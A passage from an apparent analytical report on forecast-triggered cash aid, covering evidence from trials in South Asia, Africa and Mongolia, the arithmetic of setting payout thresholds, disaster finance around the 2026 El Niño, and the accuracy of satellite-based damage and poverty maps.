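The early cash in Nepal came after the flood peaked, so the Nepali half of the trial compares fast relief with slow relief and doesn't measure what families would do with money before the water arrives. WFP's ordinary flood cash often takes two to three months, so even the "late" payments were quick by comparison, and the trial may understate the gain over normal practice.

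The trial also did not measure the advantage of waiting to see whose homes flood. WFP chose the recipients in both groups before the flood, so the study did not test whether agencies can use a forecast to pick the right people. Water entered the homes of 47% of the surveyed households in Nepal and 39% in Bangladesh, and an agency that pays in advance has to guess which homes those will be.

### Cash before the 2020 flood in Bangladesh

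Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, studied one of the first large payments triggered by a flood forecast. In July 2020, WFP sent 4,500 taka by phone to each of 23,434 households along the Jamuna. The year before, cash from the UN's emergency fund had arrived 100 days after the flood peaked.

The payments were not randomised. WFP had time to contract only one mobile-money company, bKash, so listed households without a working bKash account got nothing. The researchers used these households as the comparison group. They interviewed 9,038 households by phone ten to twelve weeks later.

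| Outcome | No cash | Early cash |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action before the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Livestock that died, per household | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, out of 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The largest effect was on hunger during the flood. In a smaller survey five months later, 29% of households that had not received the cash recalled an adult going a whole day without food during the flood, and the rate was 18 percentage points lower among households that had. People remember such days, but gratitude for the cash may have influenced some answers.

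The two groups were similar in age, family size and housing, though the paid households were slightly better educated. The researchers had no data on income or wealth before the flood, and a family that keeps its account working may be better organised in other ways. Adults in paid households ate no better than others after three months but clearly better after five, which is hard to explain as an effect of one small payment.

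The money may also have served as a warning. Only 60% of the unpaid households said they had heard that a flood was coming, so an unexpected transfer from WFP could have alerted recipients who had heard nothing that something was wrong. Pople and colleagues could not separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the cash. If the warning produced much of the benefit, a text message would achieve part of the gain at almost no cost.

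### Nigeria and Niger

*Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* (Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues, 2023) compared 725 households in north-east Nigeria that received cash before the 2022 flood with 725 that received it afterwards. The households paid before the flood took more protective steps, such as harvesting early, storing food and moving family members. The two groups did not differ significantly in what they spent on food or other goods.

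In *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*, the International Rescue Committee, which ran the programme, highlights that 57% of the early group invested in productive assets such as livestock, compared with 44% of the late group. But floods and poor access delayed the late payment by about two months, to early November, and the final survey took place in early to mid-December. Some of the 13-point gap may just reflect that the late group had only five or six weeks to invest.

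Niger's government pays households when a satellite-based index of the water available to crops falls 10% below its long-term median at the end of the growing season. The World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash* reports that the index first crossed this trigger in November 2021 and that monthly payments to 15,400 households began in March 2022. Aid normally comes three to five months later. The index detects a drought only after it has damaged the harvest, so "early" here means before people go hungry.

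The best time to pay is less obvious in a drought than in a flood. Pople, Premand and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Earlier the Better?* that rural families may sensibly eat more in some seasons, for example when field work is heavy. Their slides on the trial, *Le plus tôt, le mieux?*, report that early payments tended to improve food security more before the lean season than traditional aid did during it. But the trial did not find that early recipients kept more of their livelihoods.

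### Herders in Mongolia and Somalia

Livestock offer the clearest case for paying before a shock, because herders can buy fodder and medicine while their weak animals are still alive. *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?* (Humphrey and Kurtz, 2026), a synthesis for the aid group Mercy Corps, describes an evaluation in Mongolia in which herders received $236 before an extreme winter. On average, their food consumption barely improved, but poorer herders avoided large losses and kept enough animals to continue herding.

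Another Mongolian programme combined cash with veterinary kits. Fewer animals died and more of the young survived, but every recipient got both, so the evaluation could not show what the kits added. In their Bangladesh paper, Pople and colleagues also criticise the evaluation for its small sample and poorly matched comparison group.

In Somalia, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) randomly assigned households to receive cash as a lump sum or in instalments ahead of a forecast drought. Both improved food security and household finances, but only the lump sum significantly reduced livestock losses, probably because a $70 instalment covers a month's food more easily than a stock of fodder. Since both groups were paid early, the study can help an agency choose between a lump sum and instalments, but not decide when to pay.

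### The wider record

Most other evaluations are weaker. WFP (2025) reviewed 16 studies of its own early payments in 12 countries, of which only the trials in Nepal and Bangladesh were randomised. Thirteen of the 16 point to better food consumption, but many of the effects were either not statistically significant or not tested for significance. Nine of the reports listed in the review are unpublished internal documents.

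Other results are less favourable. In Haiti, the payments had no visible effect on diets. In Zimbabwe, households that received payments ate worse than the comparison group, although they harvested more (27.6 kg per hectare compared with 4.8). After a flood in Somalia, households that received payments ate better but resorted more often to measures such as skipping meals.

WFP argues that the many studies, despite their flaws, support each other because they reach similar conclusions. This argument holds if the flaws bias the results in different directions. But if field offices tend to pay households that are easier to reach and slightly better off, more studies would repeat the same bias.

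### The same aid sooner, or something more?

This evidence could mean that early cash helps families eat better and worry less during the worst weeks, but leaves them no better off in the end than if the cash had come later. It could also mean that early cash lets people save things that later cash cannot restore. Humphrey and Kurtz think both can be true, depending on how severe the shock is, whether the payment is large enough for its purpose, and whether families have time and a clear way to act.

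Cash helps a family more when it arrives early if protecting what the family owns costs less than replacing it. Suppose $210 of fodder and medicine would save eight goats that would otherwise die in a drought. If the same money arrives afterwards and a goat costs $50, the family can replace only four. But if the fodder and medicine would have saved only three, the family does better with the late cash. Protection is more likely to be cheaper than replacement when a severe shock is close and people know what to do about it.

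Early cash does not always give people a safe way to act on a forecast. During the 2021 drought in the Horn of Africa, Somali herders knew the forecasts, but selling animals early would have locked in a loss if the rains recovered, and moving the herd could have taken it into areas with fighting. Cash would have helped them eat, but it would not have made either choice safer.

The three conditions fit the results, but nobody has tested them separately. Nigeria had both a large payment and a severe threat, so either could explain the extra preparation. The severity labels are also debatable. Humphrey and Kurtz call the floods in the Bangladesh and Nepal trial relatively moderate, while Christian and colleagues describe both as severe. The 2020 flood in Bangladesh was among the worst in decades, and a small payment there reduced losses somewhat, though only in comparison with no cash.

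Humphrey and Kurtz also conclude that every day of earlier action matters when the aim is to prevent hardship. The data from 2020 support this only weakly. Pople and colleagues found that each extra day that cash arrived before the local peak was associated with slightly better results for life satisfaction and children's meals, but neither result was statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

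For now, the first reading has better evidence because it rests on a large randomised trial that followed people through the crisis and beyond. The second relies mainly on what families did with the money and on short-term animal losses. Nobody has shown that early recipients earn more a few years later. A review by the Start Network, a group of aid agencies, found no study that followed households for more than six months. The final survey in Nepal took place nearly eight months after the flood, and by then the two groups were alike.

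Getting the same aid sooner still helps. A family that eats in July instead of going hungry has benefited, even if neighbours who got the aid later are just as well off by September. Agencies have to decide how much to pay for that benefit.

### Does acting early save money?

Anticipation Hub's *Building the evidence for anticipatory action* reports that early action often returns 1.5 to 2 times as much per dollar as aid delivered after a shock, because goods are cheaper to buy and move beforehand and families lose less. It also warns that studies calculate returns so differently that their results are hard to compare.

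The estimated advantage of early aid depends on which costs an evaluator includes. Suppose each dollar of late aid prevents $1.50 of losses and each dollar of early aid prevents $3. If the forecasts, plans and staff needed to act early cost another 50 cents per dollar paid out, early aid prevents only $2 of losses per dollar spent. If a third of the payouts are also false alarms that prevent no losses, that figure drops to $1.33, less than for late aid.

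These overheads can be large. WFP's *Anticipatory Action Year in Focus 2025* puts the agency's portfolio at $124 million, of which $89 million was money arranged in advance. If the other $35 million was spent on building and running the systems, overheads were 39 cents for every dollar arranged in advance. Some of that spending will be useful for many years, so evaluators overstate the cost of early action if they charge it all to one flood and understate the cost if they ignore it.

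Benefits are just as hard to measure. One study may count the animals that survived, while another may assume that each family avoided a high-interest loan and multiply the saving by the number of families. The trial in Nepal and Bangladesh found no lasting difference in assets or earnings, which is a reason to be cautious about large assumed savings.

The UN's emergency fund reported delivering the 2020 payments in Bangladesh at half the operational cost of its 2019 flood response. Operational cost is only part of a programme's total cost. If delivery takes 20 cents of each dollar, halving it saves ten cents. Some of the saving may also have come from paying by phone, which WFP did in 2020 but an agency could also do after a flood. A fair test would pay two random groups the same amount by the same method at different times, and record every cost. The trials in Nepal, Bangladesh and Nigeria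 came close to that design, but Humphrey and Kurtz still list the relative cost of early and late aid as a gap in the evidence.

### How much of this concerns AI

Almost none of this evidence involves AI forecasts. The triggers in Nepal and in both Bangladesh studies combined national flood monitoring or forecasts with GloFAS, which was then a purely physical model. The Nigerian trigger used river levels, flow and rainfall, and the International Rescue Committee also drew on satellite data and local knowledge to build it. Niger used a satellite index with a fixed cut-off. None of these trials compared an AI forecast with another kind, so they can't show whether a better model would have helped.

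AI forecasts have since started to trigger payments. A framework for the Benue River in Nigeria's Adamawa State uses GloFAS and Google's Flood Hub. When its trigger was met in September 2025, WFP got cash to more than 83,500 people within 72 hours, according to Anticipation Hub (2025). This shows that WFP can deliver cash when a forecast gives only a few days' warning, but it doesn't show what the AI model added or how the families fared.

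An AI forecast could help by giving more notice, by covering rivers without gauges or by choosing the right villages more often. The trials give only a rough idea of how much more notice helps. They don't measure the other two benefits, because agencies already had forecasts for the places where recipients lived and had drawn up the lists of recipients beforehand. To measure those benefits, an agency could run an AI trigger alongside its existing one for several seasons and record which villages would have received cash under each, how early, and which of them flooded.

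## Setting the threshold that releases the money

Agencies choose a trigger months in advance, while they have time to debate it. A badly chosen trigger can waste a good forecast, whether or not AI produced the forecast.

### Six steps from forecast to payment

1. Choose the event and the action together. The design steps in PreventionWeb's *Well-designed triggers support decision-making for anticipatory action* begin with past damage and with who is exposed, and reach the choice of forecast only later. In Malawi, planners working with the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data picked dry spells, short dry periods that can damage crops and water supplies.
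2. Set the lead time by how long delivery takes. If staff need one day to confirm a forecast and two to send the cash, and families need three to use it, a five-day forecast is a day short.
3. Choose the threshold from past forecasts made at that lead time, by counting the floods caught and the false alarms at each possible value.
4. Agree on the money and the list of recipients. For most hazards the full sum goes out as soon as the forecast crosses the threshold, according to OCHA. Its cholera plan for the Democratic Republic of the Congo instead allows up to four payments of $750,000 in two years, because outbreaks start in separate health zones.
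5. Name who may override the trigger, on what grounds and by what hour.
6. Review every season, including those without a payment. After Nigeria's 2025 floods, officials, aid agencies, academics and local responders spent three days in Yola going over what had worked and where the process had broken down, according to OCHA's *After Activation Review*.

Financial Protection Forum (2025) describes how Bangladesh splits the second step into preparing to act and releasing the money. Preparations start with a GloFAS forecast ten days before the flood peak. The money is released about five days before the peak if the national flood centre forecasts that the Jamuna will rise more than 0.85 metres above danger level at Bahadurabad. A false alarm at ten days therefore takes up some staff time but releases no money.

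The plan should also define which event marks the end of the lead time. In Nigeria in 2025, the money was released when GloFAS forecast a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second at Wuroboki within five days. Yet WFP also gives the framework's lead time as 14 to 20 days before expected flooding. Both figures could be right if the five days end with high water at the gauge and the 14 to 20 days end with a later flood, but partners who read such a plan differently will prepare for different dates.

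Thompson and Gibbins (2026) surveyed and interviewed practitioners and identified three trade-offs: confidence against lead time, accuracy against simplicity, and adaptability against consistency. Calculation can partly resolve the first.

### When paying early is worth the risk

The values in this example are invented. A dollar the agency keeps for later aid is worth 1. A dollar paid before a flood is worth v = 1.3, because the family can save things that would cost more to replace. A dollar paid when no flood comes is worth w = 0.6, because a poor family still uses it but the agency can no longer give it to someone whose house has flooded.

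If p is the probability of a flood, paying now is worth pv + (1 − p)w on average, and waiting is worth 1. Paying is better when

p > (1 − w)/(v − w).

With these values the threshold is 0.4/0.7, or 57%. If w is 0.8, it falls to 0.2/0.5, or 40%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the kind of aid. Cash for a very poor family keeps most of its value if no flood comes, while a hired evacuation boat is worth almost nothing.

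The value of v is harder to defend. The flood trials found that early cash helped people during the worst weeks but left few lasting differences, so v may be closer to 1 than agencies assume. At v = 1.1 and w = 0.6 the threshold is 80%, and if v is 1 or less, the agency should never pay early.

The probability must also refer to the recipients' own villages. Suppose the river has an 80% chance of flooding the district, and such a flood would reach 60% of the villages on the list. Then p is only 48% for the average recipient, which is too low to justify paying at w = 0.6.

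### The same forecast for common and rare floods

Agencies often estimate p from the share of past alarms that were correct. For example, a forecast might predict 80% of floods and raise a false alarm in 10% of flood-free seasons.

| Over 100 seasons | Flood one year in five | Flood one year in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Floods | 20 | 5 |
| Correct alarms | 16 | 4 |
| False alarms | 8 | 9.5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 30% |
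| Average value of a dollar paid on an alarm, w = 0.6 | 1.07 | 0.81 |
| The same, w = 0.8 | 1.13 | 0.95 |

On the river that floods one year in five, paying on every alarm is slightly better than waiting. On the other river, paying on every alarm loses 19 cents of every dollar at w = 0.6 and still loses money at w = 0.8. Paying there at w = 0.6 would make sense only if the forecast gave false alarms in no more than about 3% of flood-free seasons, or if a dollar paid before a flood were worth at least about $1.95.

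For a rare disaster, an alarm of this quality should trigger only cheap steps, such as warning residents, checking the list of recipients and moving stock. The agency can pay later if a shorter-range, more certain forecast confirms the danger, or keep the money for the aftermath. A 40-year record contains only about two one-in-twenty-year floods, too few to show that a forecast predicts 80% of them.

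An agency can use the same values to compare possible trigger levels. Eight of the 40 seasons in this invented record brought floods. Each flood the trigger catches gains 0.3 of a payout compared with waiting, and each false alarm loses 0.4, or 0.2 if w is 0.8.

| Forecast river level that releases the money | Floods caught, out of 8 | False alarms, out of 32 | Net gain in payouts, w = 0.6 | Net gain in payouts, w = 0.8 |
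|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 m | 8 | 10 | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| 10.5 m | 7 | 3 | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| 11.0 m | 5 | 1 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| 11.5 m | 3 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.9 |

An agency that looks only at the overall share of correct alarms will tend to set its trigger too low. When w is 0.6, the threshold is 57%. At 10.5 metres, 70% of the alarms are right, but 11.0 metres is still the better trigger. Lowering it from 11.0 to 10.5 metres adds two correct alarms and two false ones, so only 50% of the extra alarms are right, which is below the threshold. When w is 0.8, the threshold is 40%, so the extra alarms are justified and 10.5 metres is best.

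### GiveDirectly's payments in Nigeria and Mozambique

In September 2022, GiveDirectly enrolled people in 65 villages in Nigeria's Kogi State and planned to pay about 6,000 families as soon as a major flood began. The floods were the worst in a decade, but GiveDirectly says the money arrived weeks after them. There was little reason to hold it back, since residents had told staff that the nearest markets stayed open during floods and were ten minutes away by boat.

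In Mozambique, GiveDirectly tried to pay people before a flood. In March 2023, Cyclone Freddy was about to make landfall for a second time, and Google's model forecast dangerous river levels in the area where GiveDirectly had enrolled 22 villages. Three days before the expected rise, GiveDirectly sent $225 to each of 4,183 people in 11 of them. Severe flooding never reached those villages, but it reached some nearby ones that GiveDirectly had not enrolled. Staff could see that the cyclone would probably hit hardest far to the north, but they had registered nobody there.

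The payments came to about $940,000. GiveDirectly defends them on the ground that any money helps people in extreme poverty, and 90% of the recipients had been through a significant flood in the previous year. In the formula, this is an argument for a high w. At w = 0.8 the money would still have been worth about $750,000, and at 0.6 about $565,000. The defence is reasonable for the people who were paid, but it leaves out those in the flooded villages who received nothing before the flood.

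GiveDirectly concluded that it wanted more than one trigger, because rain can flood a village without the river rising. It also planned to pay four to five days ahead, since residents had said a few days was too little time. It wanted a larger area to choose from, but enrolling more villages in person costs money that could have gone to families, and enrolling people remotely along a storm's path leaves out those without phones.

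### Kogi in 2024

GiveDirectly returned to Kogi in 2024 and picked six flood-prone wards, containing 53 communities, out of 41 that it had analysed. The engineering firm JBA turned Flood Hub's river forecasts into maps of the land that would flood. The trigger was a forecast that water would cover 20% of a community's area, and staff checked the forecasts daily against residents' reports of the water level. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) gives these numbers:

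| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Enrolled by phone within two weeks | 38,000 |
| Said they lived in one of the six wards | 18,000 |
| Confirmed as eligible and eventually paid | about 4,600 |
| Paid between 29 August and 6 October | 3,250 |
| Paid on 24 October | 1,400 |

The flood peaked on 21 October, so about 70% of recipients had received their first $105 before the peak. The rest lived in two wards where GiveDirectly had paused payments to resolve doubts about people's identities. The summary at the top of GiveDirectly's page nevertheless lists all 4,600 recipients as paid before the peak. The podcast Digital Humanitarian gives a figure of more than 4,000 people paid before the flood, presumably based on the same total.

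Other published counts describe plans or mix different groups. The International Rescue Committee (2024) said the Google grant behind the work was meant to reach 7,500 people, a target that covered two organisations and two states. AFP's *Paying out disaster relief before climate catastrophe strikes* (2024) reported 20,000 households pre-registered in Nigeria. The closest match to that number is the 18,000 people who said they lived in the right wards. AFP also wrote that more than 7,500 families in Mozambique were paid three days before a flood in 2022. That figure seems to be the sum of the 4,183 people paid in March 2023 and some 3,600 families paid a month after the predicted flood.

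All 53 communities flooded in October, so no payments in Kogi went to a community that stayed dry. This is weaker evidence for the trigger than it seems, because GiveDirectly had chosen wards that flood often, where an alarm would probably have been right whatever the model. GiveDirectly describes the approach as more precise than GloFAS but publishes no comparison. The early payments also went out 15 to 53 days before the peak, while Flood Hub forecasts seven days ahead, so earlier and smaller rises in the river probably set off the trigger. A year in which some of the wards stayed dry would test the trigger much better.

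### Turkana and the cost of being ready

In Turkana, in northern Kenya, eight IRC staff spent six months preparing to pay households before a drought or flood. They assessed needs, registered 1,300 households and monitored the government's forecasts. The forecasts never reached the threshold, so no cash went out. The preparations cost about $112,000, or $86 per registered household. In *The Price of Preparedness*, Labeille and Kirby (2026) ask whether this money was wasted or was a fair price for being ready to act.

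One season is not enough to tell, because a trigger designed for a one-in-five-year event should release nothing in most years. With the invented values above, each dollar paid in time adds 30 cents of value (v = 1.3), so the agency needs about $373,000 in well-timed payments, or $287 for each of the 1,300 households, to make up for $112,000 of preparation. If it spent the same on preparation every year and paid out one year in five, it would need to pay each household more than $1,400 each time it paid out.

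Later seasons should be cheaper, since the trigger and most of the list already exist. Agencies can also save money by using one list for several hazards, as the Turkana team did, or by starting work only once a long-range forecast shows a raised risk. Labeille and Kirby describe such lean programmes as one option, but a programme that starts late may not be ready in time.

Being ready to pay before a flood costs more than paying afterwards, even when the early payment goes out. The International Rescue Committee (2023) reports that in its 2022 programme in north-east Nigeria, early cash cost $695 per household and cash after the flood cost $598. The early transfer therefore had to be worth at least 16% more to a family to break even.

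An agency should consider these costs when deciding whether to build a system. Once the money is spent, it should ignore them when a forecast arrives. Otherwise, staff will be tempted to release money on a weak forecast to justify the months of work.

### Automatic release or expert judgement

Automatic release is fast. On 4 July 2024 the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund allocated $6.2 million for Bangladesh within 16 minutes of the flood alerts, according to Alhassan. With $2.3 million from partners, agencies reached about 430,000 people within five days of the warning. An automatic rule also prevents officials from delaying the money, which they might otherwise do because they have to explain paying for a flood that never comes but are seldom blamed for waiting until they are certain.

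Experts can notice things a rule leaves out, such as a broken gauge or a planned dam release. They can also act when several forecasts agree. In September 2024 the Nigerian Red Cross compared predictions from GloFAS, the national weather agency, the IRC and other sources. It started its flood plan after finding high probabilities of flooding in Adamawa and Nasarawa states, according to the IFRC, the international Red Cross federation.

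Many systems combine a forecast threshold with human judgment. When the forecast crossed Nigeria's threshold in September 2025, the government's hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed it, and the funds were then released (Anticipation Hub, 2025). Confirmation brings in local knowledge and the state's support. It can also let a government that would prefer not to announce a disaster block the funds, and it takes hours when a five-day forecast already leaves little time to act.

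For fast floods, it is better to send the money unless a named person stops it within a few hours, for a reason on a list agreed beforehand. If that person is ill or can't be reached, families still get paid. Some plans already have a stop mechanism, which cancels the action if the forecast changes. Anticipation Hub's *Trigger database* records these mechanisms along with lead times and forecast sources. The agency should log every override and what happened afterwards. After several seasons, the review can compare the experts' decisions with what the rule alone would have done.

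### One forecast or several

Combining forecasts can make an alarm more reliable. Suppose an agency has two forecasts that are each as good as the one in the earlier example and that err independently.

| Rule | Floods caught | False alarms in flood-free seasons | Alarms that are right, flood one year in five | Alarms that are right, flood one year in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 80% | 10% | 67% | 30% |
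| Both must give an alarm | 64% | 1% | 94% | 77% |
| Either is enough | 96% | 19% | 56% | 21% |

Requiring both makes early payment worthwhile even for the one-in-twenty-year flood, but it misses more than a third of floods. Accepting either suits warnings and other cheap steps, for which a missed flood is worse than a false alarm.

Real forecasts are less independent than this. Two river models that start from the same rain forecast will often be wrong together, so their agreement adds little. Combining a river model with an upstream gauge is better. Nigeria's Benue framework benefits from using both GloFAS and Flood Hub only to the extent that their errors differ.

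The rule also depends on why the agency adds a second source. GiveDirectly is concerned about floods caused by rain, which a river forecast would never confirm, so it needs a separate trigger that can release money on its own. But each added source makes the plan harder to explain, and people who don't understand why a neighbouring village got paid may stop trusting the programme.

### Money committed before the shock

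A trigger only works with pre-arranged finance, which is money that a fund, donor or insurer commits in advance to pay out under agreed conditions. The forecast in the first example raises alarms in 24 seasons out of 100, so a $1 million payout costs $240,000 a year on average. But the fund has to be able to pay the full million in any year, and several million if many countries cross their thresholds at once. The agency can insure against such years, but the yearly premium normally exceeds the average payout because the insurer charges for carrying the risk.

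On 12 November 2026, at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, six UN agencies launched a Disaster Risk Financing Platform to expand this kind of funding. The agencies are FAO, the International Organization for Migration, OCHA, UNICEF, UNHCR and WFP. According to allAfrica's *UN Launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform At COP31* (2026), the platform aims to secure access to more than $3 billion by 2030 and protect 75 million people, or about $40 each. Because the target is for access to money, an insurance policy counts towards it even if the policy never pays out. So far OCHA and UNICEF have taken out policies for their anticipatory programmes with help from WFP's insurance staff. WFP had helped to arrange nearly $211 million for up to 9.6 million people in 2026, according to Global Issues' *New platform aims to get money moving before disaster strikes* (2026).

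Pre-arranged finance makes up less than 2% of humanitarian funding worldwide. Labeille and Kirby note that it can also pay out after a shock, so the share spent in advance is even smaller, and far below the 5% target that a group of donors and agencies set in 2024.

With so little money, a plan can work as designed and still miss most of the people affected. Nigeria's framework released $7 million in September 2025, with $5 million from the UN's emergency fund and $2 million from the Nigeria Humanitarian Fund. It covered four local government areas in Adamawa State, while floods hit 112 such areas across the region, according to WFP.

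### Ahead of the 2026 El Niño

The El Niño of 2026 gave donors months of notice. In March a forecast released $4 million from the UN's emergency fund for a plan in Honduras. In June FAO and WFP appealed for $202 million to protect 8.8 million people in 22 countries (FAO, *Bracing for El Niño*). By 25 September they had about $40 million, according to *The Forecast Worked. The Money Did Not* (Roberts, 2026).

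The UN fund allocated money in stages. In July it was ready to pay out up to $100 million and had already allocated more than $20 million for early action in six countries, according to allAfrica's *UN Relief Chief Calls for Early Action* (2026). OCHA's *United Nations (UN) relief chief unlocks preventative funding* reports that the fund released $6 million for southern Madagascar on 4 September because of a forecast of poor rain from November to February. In the same month HelpAge International, an NGO for older people, found about $250,000 for five African countries, roughly $10 for each person it hoped to reach, according to its *Early action can reduce the impact of El Niño* (2026).

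On 21 October the UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, announced more than $50 million for 11 countries and called the next two weeks critical, according to allAfrica's *UN Agencies Appeal for Help to Protect Weakest From Unprecedented El Niño* (2026). Extreme weather had already begun by then, and part of the money probably paid for ordinary relief. Oxfam counted about $450 million worldwide to prepare for and respond to this El Niño, though the two sums may overlap. Donors gave about $2 billion for the comparable El Niño in 2015–16.

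Honduras had a trigger and got its money seven months before Fletcher's October announcement. Its plan could protect up to 65,000 people in two departments. By late September, the year's first planting had failed and the second was failing too, and the UN and its partners were asking for $60 million to help 538,000 people, about eight times as many. Roberts blames a system in which agencies must raise money appeal by appeal. A better forecast would not have released more money, because the trigger could release only the $4 million set aside.

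## Locating damage, settlements and poverty from satellite images

Most relief still begins after a disaster, when an agency has to work out where to go. Satellite images can help it find damaged buildings, people who have settled somewhere new, and poor areas. A missing roof is visible in an image, but a model has to infer poverty from roads, lights and the density of buildings, and can easily be wrong about a single village.

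### How a model maps damage

The standard damage model is a neural network with two branches, one for an image taken before the disaster and one for an image taken after. The network compares the two images and assigns a damage level to each building or pixel. Developers usually train it on xBD, a public set of images from 19 disasters in which annotators outlined the buildings and graded the damage on a four-level scale.

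In a real emergency, the earlier image may be missing or years old, and the disaster may look unlike any of those 19. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft platform that trains a small new model for each disaster, using only the image taken afterwards. An analyst marks examples of damaged buildings, intact buildings and background. The model learns from these examples and classifies every pixel in the scene. The software then lays the result over an existing map of building outlines and calculates what share of each building's pixels look damaged. One round of this process takes an hour or two.

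In a faster version, the analyst clicks on a few buildings and a simple classifier scores the rest within seconds. The best such classifier reached an AUC of 0.91 on xBD with a tenth of the labels, while a conventional network trained on all the labels reached 0.88. Building outlines match the images better in xBD than in most emergencies, so accuracy in the field will probably be lower.

Microsoft has used HASTE and its predecessors in 31 disasters since 2023. WFP and Google Research have a similar tool, SKAI. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026) lists SKAI's use after Hurricane Ian and the Pakistan floods in 2022 and the earthquake in Türkiye in 2023. The official mapping services, including the EU's Earth observation programme, Copernicus, and the UN's satellite centre, UNOSAT, still rely mainly on experts who read the images by eye. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026),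 in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, call this work slow, costly and hard to expand when several disasters strike at once.

### Damage that images hide or misdate

An overhead image mostly shows roofs. An intact roof can hide wrecked rooms, and a building whose ground floor has collapsed may look much the same from above as it did before. When a whole building collapses, rubble often lands outside its old outline, and Microsoft's software doesn't attribute that rubble to the building. Clouds can also block the view. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, they hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings around Black River.

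Small areas of damage are hard to detect in coarse images. In *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response*, Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues (2025) tested free Copernicus images with pixels 10 metres wide. Their model mapped wildfire damage well but detected none of the damage from an earthquake in Mexico, although they had trained it on other images of the same earthquake. The damaged buildings were small and scattered across a densely built-up area.

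Experts can also mistake old damage for new. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, Copernicus published a map of the village of Pa Du. EU Space's *Image of the day* said it showed more than 1,200 buildings possibly damaged or destroyed. But EBU Spotlight's *Copernicus map of damage in Myanmar village after earthquake raises questions* found an image from June 2024 showing many of those buildings already in ruins, and satellites had recorded large fires there in 2023. A method that uses no earlier image, such as Microsoft's, can lead to the same mistake.

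Damage counts also depend on how mappers treat doubtful cases. For an area around Mandalay, MIMU's *Damage Density Analysis from UNOSAT* gives 4,764 destroyed or damaged structures and another 4,369 "potentially damaged" ones, so including the latter nearly doubles the total. UNOSAT noted that nobody had yet checked the analysis in the field.

### How accurate damage maps have been

Robinson and colleagues report the following results for Microsoft's maps. Only the first row compares a map with what people found on the ground. In the other rows, an analyst judged a sample of buildings from the images, so both the map and the check miss any damage that can't be seen from above.

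| Disaster and place | Checked against | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, Rolling Fork, United States, 2023 | Field survey | 80% | 86% |
| Hurricane Melissa, Black River, 2025 | Images | 96% | 82% |
| Hurricane Melissa, Montego Bay, 2025 | Images | 86% | 71% |
| Hurricane Melissa, St Elizabeth, 2025 | Aerial photographs | 76% | 91% |
| Cyclone Gezani, Toamasina, Madagascar, February 2026 | Images | 97% | 79% |

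An agency can estimate the true number of damaged buildings by multiplying the number flagged by precision and dividing by recall. For every 1,000 buildings flagged, this gives about 850 damaged buildings in Black River and 1,200 in St Elizabeth. Comparing the uncorrected counts would therefore understate the damage in St Elizabeth relative to Black River. Microsoft flagged 8,400 of about 72,000 buildings after Venezuela's earthquakes in June 2026, but Robinson and colleagues give no precision or recall for correcting that count.

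*Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025), a study from outside the companies, tested Microsoft's model and the one by Google and WFP on 25 hospitals and 13 dialysis centres after the earthquake in Türkiye. Each model found three of the seven damaged facilities. The researchers had ground reports only for the dialysis centres, four of which were damaged. Microsoft's model found none of those four, and the Google and WFP model found one.

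With only seven damaged facilities, the true recall could lie between 10% and 82%. Both models rarely flagged undamaged facilities, so a flag was useful evidence of damage, but a missing flag was little evidence that a facility was intact. Recall improved when the researchers flagged every facility in the worst-hit quarter of small map cells. Microsoft's model then caught five of the seven and the other model four, though both also produced a few more false flags. This suggests using such maps to choose neighbourhoods for inspection and letting engineers judge individual buildings.

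Accuracy also falls when a disaster is missing from the training images. Dietrich and colleagues found that the F1 score for detecting damage from Hurricane Matthew fell from 0.62 when the model had trained on other images of the storm to 0.39 when it had not. For a wildfire in California, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.83. The most elaborate model they compared did best on familiar disasters but worse than a simple one on new ones, so a buyer should give little weight to scores from familiar disasters.

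### Finding people who are missing from the map

Displaced people often settle where maps show few or no buildings. Models can outline shelters in recent images, but standard settlement maps tend to miss refugee settlements because their developers had too few examples to train models on.

Estimating a camp's population from satellite images also requires an assumption about how many people live in each shelter. If a model counts 2,000 shelters, the camp holds 9,000 people at 4.5 per shelter and 12,000 at six. The building count is itself uncertain. In the Turkish study, the average map cell contained 36 buildings in the data behind Microsoft's model and 98 in the data behind the other, mainly because the first often merged small buildings and the second sometimes split large ones. Satellite images also can't show that a displaced family has moved in with relatives. Someone on the ground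 has to count occupants in a sample of shelters and ask about guests in nearby homes.

The IRC's plan to find uncounted children on satellite images, so that health workers can vaccinate them, is so far based on projections. The hope is to reach 10–20% more children, and Annan expects that adapting delivery routes as conditions change could cut the cost per child by 25%. If both projections held, the IRC would reach more children while spending at least 10% less in total. The pilots in Somalia could test both figures by giving some vaccination teams the new map and others the usual lists, then comparing how many unvaccinated children each team finds per day.

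### From survey villages to a poverty map

A poverty map starts with a household survey. Interviewers for the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) question families in small clusters, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) used about 70,000 of these clusters in 38 African countries to build their map in four steps.

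1. They scored each household from 0 to 100 on a wealth index based on housing and possessions such as a television or a car, and averaged the scores in each cluster.
2. They collected satellite images of a square 6.72 km wide around each cluster, both by day over many years and of lights at night.
3. They trained a neural network to predict the cluster's score from its images.
4. They divided the continent into squares of the same size and applied the network to every populated one, including those that no survey had visited.

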